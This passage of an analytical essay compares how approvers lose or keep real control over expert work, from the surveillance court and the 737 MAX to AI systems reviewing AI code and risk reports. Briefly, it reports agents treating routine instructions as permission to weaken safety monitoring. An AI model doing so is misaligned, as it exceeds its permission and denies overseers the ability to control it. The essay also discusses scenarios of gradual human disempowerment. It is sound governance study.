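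The share of pull requests that were reverted fell even though the number of reverts grew. Reverts per developer rose by a factor of about 1.4, while pull requests per developer rose by a factor of 1.8. The study did not have the information needed to tell whether the firm's customers had more trouble. Like the surveillance court's approval rate, a count of visible corrections is weak evidence about errors that nobody was in a position to notice.

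### AI systems that review AI systems

Automated review is spreading well beyond this firm. More than one in five code reviews on GitHub, the main site where programmers share code, now involve an AI agent, according to the site's figures cited in Osmani's *Agentic Code Review*. A firm can add AI reviewers cheaply, but several may provide little more scrutiny than one.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) reports a study in which 45 scientists assessed human and AI reviews of scientific papers. When AI reviewers raised a point that no human had, it was correct about 82% of the time. But two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for two humans. Code may differ from papers, but if Claude reviews a change that Claude wrote, it will probably miss some of the same problems it missed when writing, much as outside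 forecasters made the same mistake about inflation as the Bank of England.

The overlap matters more when the AI itself is under review. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists pull request monitoring as one of its safeguards. The alignment assessment in one of Anthropic's system cards, the documents that accompany its models, includes Claude's review of that assessment. Such a review can find errors, but it is not an independent check.

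METR comes closer to providing one. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with a range from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. It found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration within a year. So human review may be a bottleneck at Anthropic, but it apparently doesn't hold the company to the reviewers' pace.

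Anthropic could remove non-public information from METR's findings before publication. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that, to avoid helping competitors, the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say how much they depended on redacted material. This is more than the surveillance court's judges got from the FBI, but other outsiders have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust.

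METR's scrutiny has had some effect. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research, and expected the company to revise it. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

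Anthropic decides for itself whether it has crossed that threshold. Its policy requires progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI plausibly the cause (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" this condition. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, thinks Anthropic already has. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) disputes Anthropic's decision that its November model did not cross the threshold.

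The estimate runs from 1.1 to 2.9, so an honest assessor could choose a figure above or below two. That leaves room for the kind of bias found in banks' own risk estimates. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these abilities are getting harder to measure, so the problem may grow.

### A model that OpenAI did not release

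People at these companies can still refuse to approve a model. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, after it fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The decision was expensive for a company in close competition with others, and OpenAI released a later model in November instead. The case shows that approval was not automatic and that a bad result could reach people willing to act on it. It does not show how many faults the tests miss.

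ABC News reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had disclosed cases of agents treating routine instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring. Researchers are also trying to check models by translating their internal activity into something people can read. Jack Lindsey, who works on this at Anthropic, wrote in December 2026 that the tools already support monitors the company uses but are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. For now, a manager who approves a release depends mainly on tests of how the model behaves.

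### A proof that nobody had to read

Mathematics has a much better way to approve work that the approver cannot follow. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof ran to 17 million lines, which would take almost 12 years to read at five seconds a line and 2,000 hours a year. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean programming language community certified it as correct.

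A proof in Lean spells out every step in a form that a computer can test against fixed logical rules. A small core program tests the steps and rejects the proof if any of them fails, so the result doesn't depend on the author's honesty or reputation. Like the gauge on the brake disc, the test provides hard information. This proof was more than eight times as long as Lean's entire shared library of mathematics, which has nearly two million lines. A version of 76,000 lines followed within days, and people might be able to study that one.

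Mathematicians wanted machine checks before AI could write proofs. In 2020 Peter Scholze, a leading mathematician, asked for a machine check of his own theorem because he thought "nobody else has dared to look at the details" (de Moura 2025). About six months later, a team led by Johan Commelin confirmed the crucial step with only minor corrections. By November 2026 Claude could put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into machine-checkable form in 30 hours, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

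People still have to judge whether the formal statement means what they intend. The Riemann hypothesis concerns the points at which a certain function, zeta, equals zero. Apart from the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, it places every such point s on one line, where

real part of s = ½

The statement is short, but the definition of zeta behind it is easy to get wrong. Textbooks introduce the function as the infinite sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, which settles on a value only when the real part of s is greater than one. Lean's library assigns zero to sums that do not settle. An author who carelessly used the textbook sum would make every point in the relevant region a zero, and the "hypothesis" would be false for reasons unrelated to prime numbers. Lean would not flag the error, because every step would be valid. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had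 already worked out the theory and a formal statement for the library. An expert can check a page or two of definitions while the computer checks the 17 million lines.

No such program exists for judgments about strategy or safety. A computer can sometimes prove that software never opens a particular file, but nobody knows how to turn "this model is safe to release" or "this treaty serves the country" into a formal statement whose proof would settle the question. The proof would need premises about how people, rivals and the model will behave, and logic alone cannot supply them. The people deciding may also disagree about how much risk to accept.

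### Authors who must explain themselves

A checked proof can be correct without anyone understanding why. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, adopted experimental rules for 2027 to address a related problem. Its committee explained that AI had made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Each submission now needs a video in which an author explains the work, and nobody may submit more than five papers. Authors and reviewers may both use AI. STOC had offered authors an AI tool to find mistakes in their papers the year before, in its *Experimental Program*.

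Kostakos (2026) argues in *Ignore the Writing* that reviewers can no longer treat polished prose as a sign of months of effort and clear thought, because AI now produces it on demand. Reviewers therefore need a new signal. A video is harder to fake, though an author could rehearse a script that AI wrote.

An author can give a fluent video explanation of a proof that contains an error, and the Lean check can certify a proof that no human could explain. People sometimes come to understand a proof later. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes how Dana Moshkovitz studied OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in computer science, with colleagues and with the help of AI, and then gave talks on it. Mathematicians can wait for that understanding because a correct proof stays correct, but a company that merges code it does not understand has to run and repair it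 in the meantime. How much a person must understand before code ships is an open question, according to He and colleagues.

### Whether a board can overrule its management

A company's directors are further from the work than a code reviewer. They usually depend on managers for information. OpenAI's board still used its formal authority on 17 November 2023, when four of its six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They were directors of a non-profit that controlled the company, and they had no duty to maximise profits for investors.

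The board's dismissal of Altman was valid, but it lasted only five days. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave, and Microsoft, the largest investor, offered to hire them. Many employees also expected to sell shares soon, and a collapse would have wiped out the price they expected to get. Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had removed Altman, signed the letter too. The board reinstated Altman, and three of those four directors left it.

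The directors could remove Sam Altman as chief executive, but they could not run OpenAI without the staff who wanted him back. They gave almost no reasons for removing him, and might have kept more support if they had prepared their case better. The law firm WilmerHale later concluded that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. Helen Toner, one of the directors, said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. If so, the board also lacked information about what the company was doing.

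OpenAI reorganised in October 2025. A non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, now appoints the directors of the commercial company and can remove them, and those directors can dismiss the management. The Foundation's safety committee can also stop the release of a model. These are strong formal powers, but at the time of the change almost the same people sat on both boards, including Altman, so the Foundation was hardly independent of the company.

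Anthropic's board can dismiss its management. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, has the right to choose a majority of that board. Under rules Anthropic described in 2023, a large enough majority of shareholders can change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Governments can overrule either company. Access to two Anthropic models stopped in June 2026 after a US export-control directive, according to Bike4Mind's archive page *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*.

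The Trust can also demand an outside audit of Anthropic's risk reports, but it had not done so when The Next Web published *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Reading the reports is already a burden. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the August 2026 documents ran to 186 pages. The trustees may have been satisfied with METR's work, which Anthropic had arranged without their asking.

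## How approval lost its content, and what kept or restored it

Anthropic's trustees rely mostly on what the company tells them in writing, much as the surveillance court's judges relied on what the FBI chose to tell them. Approvers' chances of discovering that something was wrong varied widely across the seven cases.

| Approver; expert staff | Time per decision | How soon errors show | Rival experts | Approver's own staff | How control came back |
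|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance court judges; FBI agents and government lawyers | Usually a week or more | Often never, because targets do not find out | None in court | Lawyers without access to FBI files | In part, through an Inspector General |
| FAA; Boeing's engineers | Years | 19 months, in a crash | Foreign regulators | 24 engineers in its Boeing office | Grounding and a 20-month review |
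| Bank supervisors; banks' modellers | One review covers years of lending | Perhaps ten years | Other banks lending to the same borrower | Examiners, probably outnumbered | In part, through floors under the result |
| Interest rate committees; central bank economists | About six weeks in Britain | About a year | Regional and private economists | Some members have their own | Mostly never lost |
| Presidents and defence secretaries; officers in Omaha | Months for the plan, ten minutes to use it | Never tested in war | Army, Navy, science adviser | None with the target list until the 1980s | Civilian analysts obtained the list |
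| Patriot crews and Israeli officers; targeting software | A minute; 20 seconds by one officer's account | Soon for friendly aircraft, unclear for houses in Gaza | None at the console | One early hand-checked sample in Gaza | An order to ask permission, which disabled Patriot |
| Software engineers; AI systems | Often minutes | At once or years later | AI reviewers, often similar to the author | Colleagues, who are falling behind | Not for code; computer checks for mathematics |

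### The usual sequence and its exceptions

The failures follow a common sequence. The approver comes to depend on the experts for data, and the volume of work grows beyond what anyone can review carefully. The experts' good record makes further questions look wasteful. Each checker counts on another to have looked properly. Eventually the approver still signs but has little effect on the decision.

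| Step | Clear | Partial | No sign of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence on the experts' data | Court, FAA, banks, war plan, targeting | Code | Central banks |
| More work than attention | FAA, banks, war plan, Gaza, code | | Court, central banks, Patriot |
| A good record discourages questions | Patriot, Gaza | FAA, code | Court, banks, central banks, war plan |
| Checkers count on one another | Court, FAA, JPMorgan | War plan, code | Central banks, targeting |
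| The signature remains | Court, FAA, banks, central banks, war plan, Gaza | Patriot, code | |

The 737 MAX comes closest to following the whole sequence. The nuclear war plan hardly followed it, because officers in Omaha controlled the target list from the start, so presidential approval had little content to lose. The planners also had no record of success, since nobody had fought such a war. Approval can therefore become empty without a good record, and the role of a good record is the step with the least support in the cases. That role is clearest where people had watched a machine get thousands of easy cases right.

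Dependence on the experts' data is more common but does not by itself make approval meaningless. The surveillance court's judges had only the government's facts in 2025, yet they changed or refused well over a third of its proposed applications. They could read how much power the government was requesting, even if they couldn't check the facts behind the request. Code reviewers, by contrast, have everything they need on the screen but lack the time to read it.

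When machines do the work, even formal approval is starting to disappear. A Patriot battery in automatic mode fires unless somebody stops it, and at the software firm that doubled its output, about a third of the changes had no human reviewer.

Central banking is a test of whether a gap in knowledge is enough to make oversight nominal. Staff economists write most of the forecast and know more about it than most committee members do. American members nonetheless moved interest rates away from what the staff forecast implied, and British members split five to four over a forecast they had all worked on. The first two steps are missing here, because most of the data are public and the committee makes one decision at a time. A milder kind of drift did appear at the Bank of England, where staff and members corrected each forecast by hand instead of fixing the faulty model.

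This success has several possible causes, and the case does not show which matters most. Errors appear within a year or so, some members have their own economists, and part of the decision concerns values that no forecast can settle. But the case does show that approvers do not need to match the experts' skill to keep control, since the American committee kept it even in years when its forecasts added nothing to the staff's.

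### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

The philosopher John Hardwig held that a layperson's trust in an expert is necessarily blind. Goldman (2001) disagreed in *Experts*. He imagined a novice who hears two experts contradict each other and has no time to learn the subject, and listed five kinds of evidence that might justify trusting one over the other: their arguments, agreement from other experts, other experts' appraisals of them, their interests and biases, and their track records. Most approvers are worse off than Goldman's novice because they hear from only one team.

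*Arguments.* A novice usually can't tell whether a technical premise is true, but can notice whether each expert answers the other's objections. An expert who always has a rebuttal, when her opponent never does, probably knows more. Goldman puts less weight on quick and smooth answers, since a well-coached witness can give those too. No opposing expert spoke at Kennedy's briefing on the war plan, so he could not make this comparison. Dean Acheson's questions partly made up for this, because the answers showed how little a first strike would protect the country. Somebody at the FAA could have asked where Boeing got its four-second figure for a pilot's reaction. Even a non-engineer could doubt that a rule for test pilots applies to a surprised airline crew.

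*Agreement.* A second expert's support may be worth nothing. Suppose expert X believes a hypothesis H, and Y agrees. Goldman shows that Y's agreement is further evidence only if

P(Y agrees | X believes H and H is true) > P(Y agrees | X believes H and H is false)

Suppose the novice starts at even odds and X is right 80% of the time. X's opinion raises the probability of H to 80%, and agreement from an equally reliable Y who worked independently raises it to 94%. But if Y goes along with X nine times in ten whether X is right or wrong, Y's agreement leaves the probability at 80%. This happens whenever Y is as likely to agree with X when X is wrong as when X is right, even if Y sometimes disagrees.

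The FBI managers who approved the Carter Page applications were close to this position, because they got their facts from the same case agents. Private forecasters of British inflation were more independent of the Bank of England, yet they made almost the same errors.

AI models have a similar problem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, against roughly 0.1 to 0.3 for people in a crowd. If n forecasters make errors of the same typical size with correlation r, averaging their forecasts multiplies that size by

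√((1 + (n − 1)r)/n)

Consulting all three models, with a correlation of 0.77, therefore removes about 8% of the typical error, while consulting three people, with a correlation of 0.2, would remove about 32%. GPT-4o is an old model by now, but better models' errors may be no less correlated. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes became more alike as their abilities improved. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found more correlated errors among more accurate models, and among models from the same developer.

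*Appraisal by other experts.* Goldman includes degrees and professional licences here and treats them as another form of agreement, so they have the same weakness. Boeing's authorised representatives had technical qualifications and the FAA's approval, but still faced pressure from their employer. An appraisal is worth more when the appraiser sees how the experts work. Ben Bernanke, who watched the Bank of England's forecasters at work, found outdated software that the published forecasts would not have revealed. At Anthropic, METR likewise saw internal evidence that its readers could not.

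*Interests and biases.* Evidence of an expert's interests and biases is often the easiest for a novice to get. Goldman cites Friedberg and colleagues' 1999 comparison of studies on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those with pharmaceutical sponsors. Companies may have paid for studies of more promising drugs, so the gap doesn't measure dishonesty, but it is a good reason to ask who paid. Approvers could have asked a similar question about the JPMorgan office that proposed a new risk model while it was over its risk limit, or about the Strategic Air Command, whose budget gained from a longer target list. The test works badly when a whole profession shares a bias, because the novice has no unbiased expert for comparison.

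Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the best evidence of all. Hardly anyone can say now whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there that day will know. So a novice can check an expert's past answers without being able to produce them, and can then give some credit to people that expert trained or recommends.

The method suits inflation forecasts, which anyone can compare with later figures, but not a nuclear war plan, which has no results to compare it with. Patriot crews had plenty of evidence, but most of it was about ordinary aircraft rather than incoming missiles. Bank supervisors had the right kind of evidence but too little of it.

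*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* doubts that such tests reliably give a novice a better-justified opinion, and recommends giving up on the problem. That may be right for someone reading about a scientific dispute at home, but a regulator or a president can demand documents, hire people who understand them, and postpone the decision until somebody has answered the questions.

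### When rivals inform an ignorant judge

Courts and newspapers often hope that the truth will come out if both sides speak. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985) shows when it does. In the paper's model, experts have a stake in the decision and may withhold information, but the judge can verify whatever they present.

A sophisticated judge may need only one expert. Suppose a garage earns money by selling new brake discs, and can either show a customer how thick her old ones are or say nothing. If she knows this, she should take silence to mean that her discs are fine. The garage then has to show her the measurement whenever the discs are worn, so she learns the truth from one self-interested mechanic. This works only if she knows that the measurement exists and which result the garage would like to show.

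Now suppose she leases the car from a company that would have to pay for the discs. The company will show her the measurement if the discs are sound, and the garage will if they are worn. Either way, she sees the evidence without needing to know what to ask for. Milgrom and Roberts find that competition can replace the judge's own knowledge when the experts' interests are sufficiently opposed, as they are here, or when the judge is trying to serve the experts' own welfare. In other settings, the judge needs both competing experts and scepticism about whatever they leave out.

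Later work complicates the result without overturning it. *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (2020) shows that when one adviser's gain is always another's loss, there is always a stable outcome in which they reveal everything, but it also cites studies of other settings in which competition reduces disclosure. *Competition in Costly Talk* (2021) considers two equally informed opponents who face a penalty for lying. The judge can always choose correctly if the penalty is prohibitive, but she may just hear two conflicting stories if it is small. *Special Interests and the Media* (Shapiro 2016) describes how this can happen in public debate. A journalist who wants to avoid taking sides passes on false but credible claims from interest groups, and voters can stay ignorant even if the journalist knows the truth.

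A criminal wiretap is fairly close to the favourable case, since the defendant wants to expose a bad warrant and often gets the chance at trial. The Navy also had strong reason to expose waste in the Air Force's nuclear targeting. Its leaders knew enough to call the plan excessive, but a president could not verify from a general complaint which weapons were unnecessary.

Business rivals may not expose each other's errors if they all want the same thing from the approver. Banks compete for customers, but they all benefit from lower capital requirements, so none has much reason to tell a supervisor that the whole industry's estimates are too low. Rivals may also rely on the same data, so even sincere opponents can make the same mistake. An AI reviewer from the same developer as the AI author probably has this weakness, even if users tell it to be critical.

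### Which remedies have worked

Institutions usually adopted several remedies at once, often after a disaster, so their separate effects are hard to measure. The evidence best supports giving the approver its own staff with access to the raw material, followed by hard limits that do not depend on the experts' model, then random audits, rival analysis and personal liability. The order of the last three is much less certain than the top of the ranking.

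#### Own staff with the raw material

Franklin Miller's small group found the flaws in the war plan only after it obtained the target data. Once the FAA's own staff examined the design of MCAS, the agency understood the system well enough to correct it.

The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's biggest banks, spent several years reviewing their internal models. The review produced more than 5,000 findings for banks to correct (ECB, 2021). It also raised the banks' risk-weighted assets, the total on which supervisors base capital requirements, by about €275 billion. At a basic requirement of 8%, that means about €22 billion more capital. The increase was 12% for the models concerned, and the ECB attributed it to banks underestimating their risk. Some of the increase was a precaution where the right figure was uncertain, so 12% probably overstates the banks' error.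 Even so, supervisors found many problems that earlier approvals had missed.

Staff without access achieve much less. The surveillance court's lawyers asked the government useful questions about its drafts but could not find an interview that the FBI had left out. The FAA's small Boeing office, however, would have needed more than access.

This remedy is slow and expensive; Miller's work took years. An approver's own advisers can also make the experts less candid. Park and Squintani (2025) model a leader who can consult a loyal but less informed adviser, a better-informed but more biased one, or both. The leader sometimes does better without the loyal adviser, because the better-informed one is then more truthful. If a president sends his own analysts to check the planners, the planners may tell him less, which is one reason the analysts need the files as well as the briefings.

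#### Hard limits

A limit on the results of experts' work can protect an approver who never understands that work. The floor under banks' capital requirements removes most of the benefit a bank gets from an optimistic model, regardless of who wrote the model or why. The ECB used similar limits while banks were correcting their models. In most cases where requirements might be too low, it made the bank multiply its risk estimates by a set factor or keep them above a minimum.

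Overseers have to limit something the experts can't redefine. The planners supplied the probabilities used in the nuclear guidance's 95% rule, so the rule was less strict than it looked. A ceiling on the total number of weapons would have forced them to choose between targets and explain the choice.

Such limits are crude. The capital floor penalises honest banks with very safe borrowers, and the Air Force's order that Patriot crews ask before firing could have left soldiers defenceless against a missile.

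#### Random audits

An auditor can examine a few decisions thoroughly instead of glancing at all of them. Suppose an FBI agent files 20 applications with serious errors, and an inspector picks 5% of all applications at random. The chance that the inspector picks at least one of the agent's is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

If the inspector notices the error only half the time, the chance of catching the agent falls to about 40%. That may still make agents careful, provided they can't predict which files the inspector will open. In the cases, audits clearly uncovered problems, but there is much less evidence that they changed anyone's behaviour afterwards.

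Audits can also turn into a ritual. *The Audit Society* (1997), by Michael Power, a professor of accounting at the London School of Economics, describes this in British public life, where auditing spread in the 1980s and 1990s. Auditors often could not judge the work of a hospital or a university, so they checked its internal system for controlling that work. The organisations responded by producing records that an auditor could check.

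Power saw two ways for this to go wrong. In what he called decoupling, a separate office keeps auditors satisfied while everyone else carries on as before. In colonisation, staff rearrange their work around whatever the auditors count. Both can reassure outsiders without good reason, and when a scandal follows, people tend to demand more auditing. Power interpreted a trend and did not measure how often audits fail, so his book is better evidence of how checks lose their content than of whether most do.

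After the panel blowout of January 2024, FAA head Mike Whitaker similarly told senators that the agency's approach had been "too focused on paperwork audits" and not focused enough on inspections, Newsday (2024) reported. The FBI's file checks were also weak because they could not reveal what an agent had left out. The more useful audits examined the aircraft or the case files themselves.

#### Rival analysis

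Economists at the regional Reserve Banks give members of the Federal Open Market Committee an alternative to the staff forecast, and the members sometimes act on it. Rival analysis has been less effective elsewhere. Well-informed critics in the Army and Navy failed to shrink the first war plan, and private forecasters failed to predict British inflation, as did the Bank of England. Rival analysis often costs less than building a large staff, but the approver has to find rivals with different data and different interests and give them enough access to prove their claims.

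#### Personal liability

Penalties for careless directors or dishonest experts have the least evidence behind them. Insurers paid for the settlement between Boeing's directors and shareholders, so it probably did little to punish the directors. The court's ruling may have done more good by requiring boards to make sure safety problems are reported to them. *Seeking Information* (Swank 2000) argues that penalties for lying and concern for reputation do not always make interested parties tell policymakers the truth. It suggests that governments set up their own agencies to collect the information, because they can then influence what the people collecting it want.

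Liability can also give directors some reason to prefer fewer warnings, since they may have to answer for every warning they receive, unless the law also punishes them for failing to ask. The Delaware ruling against Boeing's board moved the law towards doing so. But a nervous board can satisfy a duty to ask by commissioning long reports that nobody reads closely, which would bring back the problem Power described.

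## Whether the precedents make AI-deference scenarios more plausible

The remedies that worked best in the human cases took a long time. Franklin Miller's analysts needed years to understand the nuclear war plan, and the FAA spent 20 months on one aircraft. Forecasters who expect people to defer to AI think competition will leave company leaders and governments far less time. Others find the human record reassuring because people have relied on better-informed advisers for centuries. Some doubt that the record is much of a guide to AI.

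### How competition could make refusal too expensive

Redwood Research's Greenblatt and Stastny argue that as AI improves, refusing to defer becomes less competitive and less feasible for more and more decisions. They think AIs about as capable as top human experts might run more than 30 times faster than people. If an executive takes a day to consider a proposal, her AI staff could do about a month's work in that time. A rival who approves at once would be about a month's work ahead, provided the proposals are good. At first people might still make the strategic choices while AIs do everything else, but Greenblatt and Stastny expect that even asking people for advice could eventually be too slow.

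They also think that deferring in a rush carries huge risks, and they would much prefer to buy more time. If no time is available, they think deferring to AIs that are barely capable enough is probably the best remaining option. On this account, conscientious leaders might approve what their AIs decide because every alternative looks worse.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extend the argument to whole societies. They think institutions have served people partly because those institutions needed them. A government needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, some of whom can refuse to cooperate. States that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and have less need to listen to them. If AI did most of the work, every state might be in that position. In the paper's milder scenario, elections continue and politicians officially decide, but they ask AI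 which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law means. This can happen without an AI seizing power, because organisations that keep strict human oversight lose out to those that don't.

The child king and his vizier in *Types of Handoff to AIs* fit this account well. Power can pass to the vizier without anyone deposing the king if waiting for the king to understand each decision would do the kingdom too much harm.

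The human cases give the competitive argument some support. As the 737 MAX project went on, the FAA delegated more certification plans to Boeing, which was racing Airbus. At the software firm that doubled its output, the share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. But an executive had chosen the firm's target and could have chosen a lower one. Rivals could also remove the pressure by slowing down together. The AI Futures Project's own recommendation, *AI 2040*, has the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

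Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios like Kulveit's include plenty of feedback that makes the trend worse but none that resists it. People who expect to lose influence may organise, and could redirect or reverse the trend before the technology arrives. Congress did resist in this way when it took powers back after the 737 MAX crashes, but by then 346 people had died. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that such resistance would be enough. For example, if a state protected its citizens by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income, the citizens would depend on a state that no longer depended on them.

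### Hanson's monarch and the normal-technology view

*Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019), by the economist Robin Hanson, responds to a scenario by the AI researcher Paul Christiano in which AI gets very good at pursuing goals that are easy to measure, such as profit or a low number of complaints to the police. These measures gradually diverge from what people wanted, and people lose the ability to steer society.

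Hanson replied that this describes an agency problem, which arises whenever someone (the principal) pays an agent to act for them. When the principal cannot see everything the agent knows and does, the agent may earn extra, which economists call an *agency rent*, and the principal may get less of what she wants. Hanson finds it plausible that both losses grow roughly in proportion to the value of the work. If an adviser produces work worth 100 and the principal keeps 80, she loses 20%. If a better adviser produces 200, she gains from the change unless she loses more than 60%.

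Research on agency has found many conditions that make agents harder to manage, including hidden information, noisy results, and agents who are hard to replace or can easily coordinate with one another. Hanson points out that greater intelligence is not among them. He imagines a twelve-year-old monarch choosing advisers, and finds it far from obvious that the child does worse with more capable ones. He thinks anyone who believes AI is radically different should have to show why.

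The human cases mostly fit Hanson's list of conditions. The FAA lacked information that Boeing's engineers had and that Boeing had reasons to withhold, but the engineers did not outwit the agency. Economists at central banks know more than most of the committee members they serve, yet the committees have kept control. But the list is less comforting than Hanson's conclusion, because AI may meet several of the conditions on it. Copies of one model could coordinate very easily, and a model can act on considerations that its users never see.

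The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are optimistic for a different reason. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they concede that a person who must approve every AI action usually either becomes a rubber stamp or loses to a less careful competitor, but they regard such approval as an extreme and rather poor form of control. They prefer audits before deployment, monitoring that alerts a person to unusual events, automatic shut-offs, and permissions that limit each system to the access its task requires. A growing part of human work would then be controlling AI in these ways. The floor under banks' capital requirements similarly protects the supervisor whether or not anyone has understood the bank's model.

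Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to drive most of this, with regulation where market forces fall short. Waymo developed self-driving cars cautiously and came to lead the industry. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. In earlier industries, steamboat, mining and meatpacking companies competed by cutting corners on safety, and stopped after regulation made them bear the cost of their accidents.

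However, the public may never learn who was careless in setting a poor long-term strategy, as it quickly does after a car crash. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave military AI out of their analysis, so their argument does not cover the war plan or the targeting systems. And they expect that there will be few tasks at which AI far outperforms people who use it.

Narayanan and Kapoor said what would count against their view in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a November 2025 Asterisk article written with three of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*. Both camps agreed that the normal-technology view would have failed if, within a decade, companies developed and deployed AI that could do virtually everything as well as top humans. Both also expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. A year after the article, Levent Alpöge and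 Claude produced their computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge took part, so the proof was not fully independent work by an AI, but it makes that forecast look much too cautious. The proof is less relevant to Narayanan and Kapoor's main argument, that organisations adopt new tools slowly. But the leading AI companies don't fit that argument well either, because they have adopted their own tools very fast.

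The camps disagree less about present policy. They all think that AI alignment is unsolved and that current systems should not have autonomous control of nuclear weapons, technology companies or government decisions.

### What the agency models leave out

Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson examined Hanson's argument in 2020 and concluded that existing agency models provide little evidence about AI in either direction. They searched widely and asked several specialists, but found only two papers in which the principal was less rational than the agent. Most models assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take, so they cannot show whether an AI will surprise its owners. Most also assume that courts will enforce contracts, which may not hold for an AI that the authorities cannot restrain.

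They also asked Christiano whether his scenario required unusually large agency rents. He said it did not. AIs might earn ordinary rents and use them to accumulate influence until people had only a small share of influence over the future. People might be richer and still have lost something they cared about. Agency models estimate how much an agent can keep, but not what it does with its gains.

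Hanson replied that he had claimed only that the burden of argument lay with the other side. He said that critics could dismiss any theory by pointing to its assumptions, and that simple models such as supply and demand are still useful. He added that he knew of models with limited principals and perfectly rational agents, and that the agents in them did not earn huge extra rents. This is a fair defence of economics, but two papers, or even a handful, cannot support much confidence about a gap in ability far larger than any they were meant to describe.

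Christiano had a better reply to the example of the child monarch. He argued that the child suffers when the king next door gets much smarter advisers, because the child must defer more and more to his own advisers to keep up. Hanson and Christiano could both be right. Abler advisers may leave the child better off than worse ones would, and he may still have less say in how his kingdom is run than he did before either king had such advisers.

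Aghion and Tirole's model helps to separate how likely overseers are to defer from whether deferring harms them. Christiano thought economists would usually treat a gap in intelligence like a gap in information. In the model, a less able superior finds it harder to learn what projects are worth. This leaves her better off when her interests are closely aligned with her subordinate's and worse off when they aren't, but it reduces her effective control over decisions in both cases. So a wider skill gap makes people more likely to approve work they don't understand, but whether they regret it depends mainly on what the AI is trying to achieve.

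Delegating every decision to an AI would make sense only if congruence were very high. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) examines when a person should be willing to do this. If the person and the AI share the same values, the person must totally trust the AI's beliefs. If their values differ, the difference must be tiny. A good record at writing code may justify letting an AI write more code, but it falls far short of this standard for an AI that would also negotiate treaties.

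### How AI staff differ from human staff

The gap in skill is already wide in some areas. In Anthropic's experiment on supervising stronger models, Claude agents did far better than two human researchers. The evidence for a gap in strategy is thin, because Claude models beat researchers' choices mainly in cases where the researchers had gone wrong, and another copy of Claude judged them. A wide gap matters less if a computer can check the answer, as it can with a formal proof.

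The evidence that speed weakens oversight is better. Anthropic calls human review of its code a bottleneck. At the software firm, the number of changes roughly tripled, and the number that nobody reviewed grew about ninefold. This happened because the reviewers had more to read than they could manage, not because they had become careless.

A flaw in an AI model is present in every copy of it, while an officer in Omaha who misjudged a target made only one mistake. AI reviewers of scientific papers made the same criticisms as one another far more often than human reviewers did, which suggests that they also miss the same things. The advantage of identical copies is that a developer who finds a flaw can correct them all at once, whereas a regulator who catches one careless engineer learns little about the others.

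Logs should help overseers, because a company can record everything its AI staff read and write. A complete log of the FBI's work on Carter Page would have included the interview the agents left out of their applications, but somebody would still have had to look for it. AI staff produce far more text than FBI agents do, so companies will need other AIs to read most of it. In 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents had weakened safety monitoring, which shows that this arrangement can fail too. Logs are probably most useful to an investigator who already suspects something.

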